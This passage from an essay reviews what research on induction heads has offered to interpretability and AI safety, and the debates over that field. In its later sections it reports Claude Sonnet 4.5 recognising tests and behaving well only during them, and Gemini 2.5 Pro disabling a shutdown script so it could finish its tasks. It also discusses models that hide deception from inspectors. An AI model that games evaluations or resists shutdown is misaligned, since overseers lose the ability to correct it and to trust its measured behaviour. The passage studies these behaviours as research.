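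This is only mildly reassuring. Their experiments tested for copying and prefix matching, so they could have missed an optimiser, and their ablations covered only models with up to six layers. Some small transformers do learn to optimise in a narrow sense. D'Angelo and Flammarion's models learned something close to a step of mirror descent, but used it only to estimate how a sequence had been generated, which is far from having goals. In large models, much of few-shot accuracy depends on function vector heads, and researchers don't yet understand well how those heads turn examples into a task.

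Olsson and colleagues also hoped to connect circuits with scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size, data and computation. They compared scaling laws to thermodynamics, which relates temperature to pressure without following individual particles. Statistical mechanics connects thermodynamics to the behavior of those particles. The bump in the loss curve gave them the first similar connection they knew of in machine learning, because a circuit could explain this feature of the overall loss.

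None of this provided a plan for understanding large models. Olah (2023) described Anthropic's work as laying a foundation and conceded that the longer-term path to scaling it up "has often been obscure".

### Did interpretability find anything that ordinary tests had missed?

Nanda had published a list of 20 ways interpretability might help with safety. One was better prediction of future systems, and he gave the example of induction heads, which show how rapidly a model may gain a capability during training. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, disputed most of the list and this example in particular. He described induction heads as progress towards reverse-engineering "the mechanism of regex in LLMs". (A regex, or regular expression, is a pattern for searching text.) He admitted that this remark was a feeling, not an argument.

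He argues that ordinary measurements had already revealed the sudden change. Anyone can record the loss during training or periodically ask a model to copy random tokens. In his view, interpretability added only that certain heads appear at the same time, which doesn't help people extrapolate to future models. He says researchers usually observe a phenomenon before explaining it, and he asks for counterexamples.

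Nanda is right about how this discovery began, since Olah noticed the bump in an ordinary loss curve. But there are counterexamples, such as the smeared-key experiment and the odd-even attention pattern that Edelman and colleagues predicted. Both were predictions about small models, though, and neither concerned a worrying capability. Aoyama and colleagues' formula is closer to what Nanda had in mind, but a test of copying might have served them nearly as well as attention scores.

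In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël cites Redwood's causal scrubbing of induction heads and finds it worrying that explaining even a two-layer model took so many refinements.

He spends longer on deception, which he takes to be the main motivation for interpretability research. Researchers hope to look inside a model and detect whether it is behaving well only because someone is watching. He doubts that inspecting parts one by one could reveal this. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous model or to one that can merely recognise a gun. He also quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who points out that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. It might behave well under supervision as a general strategy, without any specific plan for an inspector to find.

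The first objection applies well to induction heads. An induction head performs the same operation whether it is completing a surname, a recipe or a stolen password, so finding one does not show whether the model is dangerous. Any danger would come from the text and from what the rest of the model does with it.

Charbel-Raphaël also warns that successful interpretability could help people build more capable models. Induction heads support this point, perhaps more than he realised, because the most direct practical uses of the finding did not aim to make models safer. H3 was an attempt at an alternative to attention that needs less compute, and Zisman and colleagues' layer for reinforcement learning reduced the data an agent needed.

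Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to Charbel-Raphaël that this was "the wrong type of reasoning to do about novel scientific research", because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. This is true of some breakthroughs, but the same argument could excuse any line of research that has not yet proved useful. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues more narrowly that anyone who dismisses the whole field must show that, in the vast majority of plausible futures, it would not noticeably improve safety. A defender therefore needs only plausible assumptions about how models work, even if they fail in exceptional cases.

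### Are models too complicated to explain?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more generally against the field. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracing every molecule, and they call the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". They don't discuss induction heads, but their examples include the Chinchilla study, which they criticise for taking months and giving only a partial explanation.

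Their most specific argument is that an explanation short enough to hold in mind must leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while people want an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would need so large a model.

Redwood's experiment shows the same trade-off on a small scale. The textbook account of an induction head fits in a sentence or two, but it explained only about a third of the loss gap. Explaining most of the rest required a much longer account.

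The comparison with the weather works less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who advised looking for general rules at the level with the most invariances. The induction rule seems to be one. It holds whatever the tokens are, and Saldaña Ulloa found heads that follow its attention pattern in all eight models he tested. The researchers who defined induction heads by their behaviour in 2022 had also stopped working at the lowest level, the weights, because it was too complicated in large models.

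Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach, representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity spread across many neurons. The work on function vectors suggests that representation engineering and circuit analysis can help each other. Representation engineers favour interventions such as adding a vector to the residual stream, and this worked much better once Todd and colleagues had identified the individual heads that mattered.

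### Google DeepMind changes its aims

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had spent the past year moving away from complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers work instead on direct obstacles to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, presented the change as his team's current thinking.

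The Google DeepMind team was disappointed by progress, its own and others', on the more ambitious goal of full reverse engineering. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations, but could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the team expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Google DeepMind lists self-repair as one obstacle to full reverse engineering. In self-repair, other parts of a model compensate for one that an experimenter removes, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

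The team's main illustration is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well during them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than anything they got from sparse autoencoders. The researchers did not need to find a circuit, and by the team's own definition their work was not mechanistic interpretability, because they used the model's internals to control it rather than explain it.

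In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Charbel-Raphaël had guessed in 2023 that if DeepMind discovered deception in a model, it would more likely be through ordinary prompting than through interpretability alone. Gemini turned out not to be deceptive, but the team used the kind of method he expected. Nanda has also told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he is now "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations.

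A Google DeepMind team recommends that each project have a "proxy task", an objective test that tracks progress towards a goal that matters for safety. Much of the research on induction heads would fall short, because the team holds work on toy models and very small language models, such as GPT-2 small, to a higher standard. It worries that these models have quirks that do not generalise.

A proxy task can also be a prediction about what an intervention will do, as long as researchers do not state the result purely in interpretability terms. The smeared-key experiment meets this condition because it tested a predicted change in how well a model uses context. Bi-Induct shows why the condition is useful, since it produced more induction-like heads in the smaller models without making them better at few-shot tasks.

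The choice of test still matters. The token-loss difference is objective and easy to calculate, but a team that used it as a proxy for few-shot ability would have measured the wrong thing.

Readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about what the change meant. One long-standing sceptic thanked Nanda for announcing it openly, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of deference towards Olah. Another reader objected to the new approach, arguing that important science often comes from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. The team accepts that some of the field should follow curiosity but thinks too many researchers already do.

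### The defence of complete understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* the same month, and later stressed that it was his personal opinion. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing messages. Each message gives a little information, but together they can confuse or mislead the programmer. A debugger lets the programmer see at once which assumptions were mistaken.

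He also expects AGI to look very different from current models. If researchers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. An understanding of why it works might carry over to new systems, or at least give some warning before the method fails.

Gao thinks progress towards full understanding is real and measurable. The 2022 circuit for names contained more than two dozen heads with 64 channels each, or well over 1,500 channels, and left the MLP blocks unexplained. His team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models that it trains from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. He acknowledges that every current method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

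He hopes that if researchers fully understood a model like GPT-1, they would learn how to build an understandable GPT-2. Work on induction heads partly supports this hope, since heads first found in two-layer models also appeared in much larger ones. But results from the small models didn't reliably predict how much the heads matter for few-shot learning in large ones. A complete and correct account of a small model could still mislead people about a larger model that does the same job differently.

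One commenter on Gao's essay thought full understanding was impossible because an AI system contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. The commenter had once been more hopeful about answers that are merely robust, but lost confidence because of self-repair and negative heads, both found in the 2022 circuit for names.

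Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that simpler methods may stop working once developers rely on them. Training a model against a signal from its internals rewards changes that hide that signal. Developers who understood the cause of the underlying problem might be able to fix it directly.

A mathematician asked whether there might be a good explanation for each small region of the data but none for all of it. Induction heads make this seem quite possible, because the same heads in GPT-2 small copy tokens in random text and signal a name's position in the names task. To cover both cases with one description, a researcher would need to describe what the heads write independently of how later heads use it.

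### Does the field need a theory of explanation first?

Some researchers think the dispute is hard to settle because the field has not agreed on what counts as an explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They define the field as the search for explanations that are about the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, give a causal mechanism, and could be proved false by evidence.

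The two-head account of induction seems to meet all four. It specifies particular heads and what each one passes to the next, and Redwood was able to show where it was wrong. A high prefix-matching score does not qualify by itself, because it measures where a head attends but not how it does so or what effect this has.

*Position* (2026) calls for a more formal approach, arguing that interpretability must be defined through symmetries before it can guide action. It proposes four symmetries that would characterise the models a given person can interpret. It uses category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and treats alignment, intervention and counterfactual reasoning as forms of a single operation.

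Researchers found induction heads and worked out their basic mechanism without an agreed definition of explanation, which is evidence against insisting on theory first. A definition did help later, when causal scrubbing in effect turned a strict definition of a good explanation into an experiment and uncovered errors that the attention maps and eigenvalues had not shown. But the most damaging confusion in this literature came from using one term for both the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy. A better theory of explanation would not have prevented that, because people disagreed about what they were explaining.

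Other philosophers are closer to the researchers who start with tools. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that much work on explainable AI divides a system into pieces without showing how it works as a whole, which people need to understand to make it safe. They recommend the coordinated strategies that biologists use to discover mechanisms. The 2022 study of induction heads had already taken this approach by observing how models developed, changing their architecture and removing parts.

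In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts, who favours causal theories of how models work, responds to the view that AI is an engineering discipline and can do without deep understanding. He calls this a "wait and see" position. He grants that it may be reasonable, but says that if he held it, he would hope someone else was willing to take the opposite view.

Singular learning theory is a theory of learning rather than explanation. Gao lists it among promising directions because it might explain how models generalise. Hoogland and colleagues' measurement, which came from this theory, could mark the stages of training but could not by itself show what had formed in each.

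In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues agree that the field lacks a standard, and they propose judging a finding by whether it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. By that standard, induction heads have influenced the design of some architectures but have been much less useful for safety.

### What safety research has taken from induction heads

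*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field to find out whether understanding how models work makes them safer. It uses induction heads as a case study in its chapters on extracting features, on circuits and on how models learn. Its chapter on safety applications covers methods such as editing what a model knows, steering it and monitoring its activations, and has no case study on induction heads. Google DeepMind's list of useful results includes evidence that models plan ahead, ways to find out what a model learned in fine-tuning, and insight into the causes of deceptive behaviour, none of which depends on induction heads.

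The closest thing to a safeguard based on induction heads is a proposal to limit their influence when a model gets stuck repeating itself. Repetition is a problem of reliability more than safety, and Doan and colleagues found that removing the heads also damaged the model's ability to follow patterns in its prompt.

The finding has had more influence on how people do research. Researchers now routinely start by scoring heads on repeated random tokens, and the causal scrubbing and ACDC papers both tried their methods on induction heads. The Mamba paper uses the name "induction heads" for a test that a model can pass without any attention heads.

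It has also shaped how people enter the field. When Nanda spoke to AXRP in 2023, he had left Anthropic and was producing resources for newcomers alongside his own research. *200 COP in MI Analysing Training Dynamics*, part of his list of concrete open problems, recommends the 2022 paper as a good example of how to study training mechanistically. He argues that neural networks easily mislead people, so it helps to start with a network that somebody really understands.

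Google DeepMind thinks the skills of interpretability researchers transfer well to safety problems that have little to do with reverse engineering, and that most of the field's contributions to safety so far have been methods rather than facts about particular models. If so, induction heads may have helped mainly by giving researchers a circuit small enough to learn on. It is hard to know how much they helped, because the same researchers might have learned as much from another circuit, and some methods, such as comparing two prompts to get a steering vector, don't require knowing about any circuit.

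Circuit analysis has an uncertain place in safety work. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks. Suppose a safety team in 2023 had relied on the 2022 paper and switched off a large model's induction heads to stop it from learning new tasks from its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt's evidence suggests the model might have kept much of the ability the team thought it had removed.
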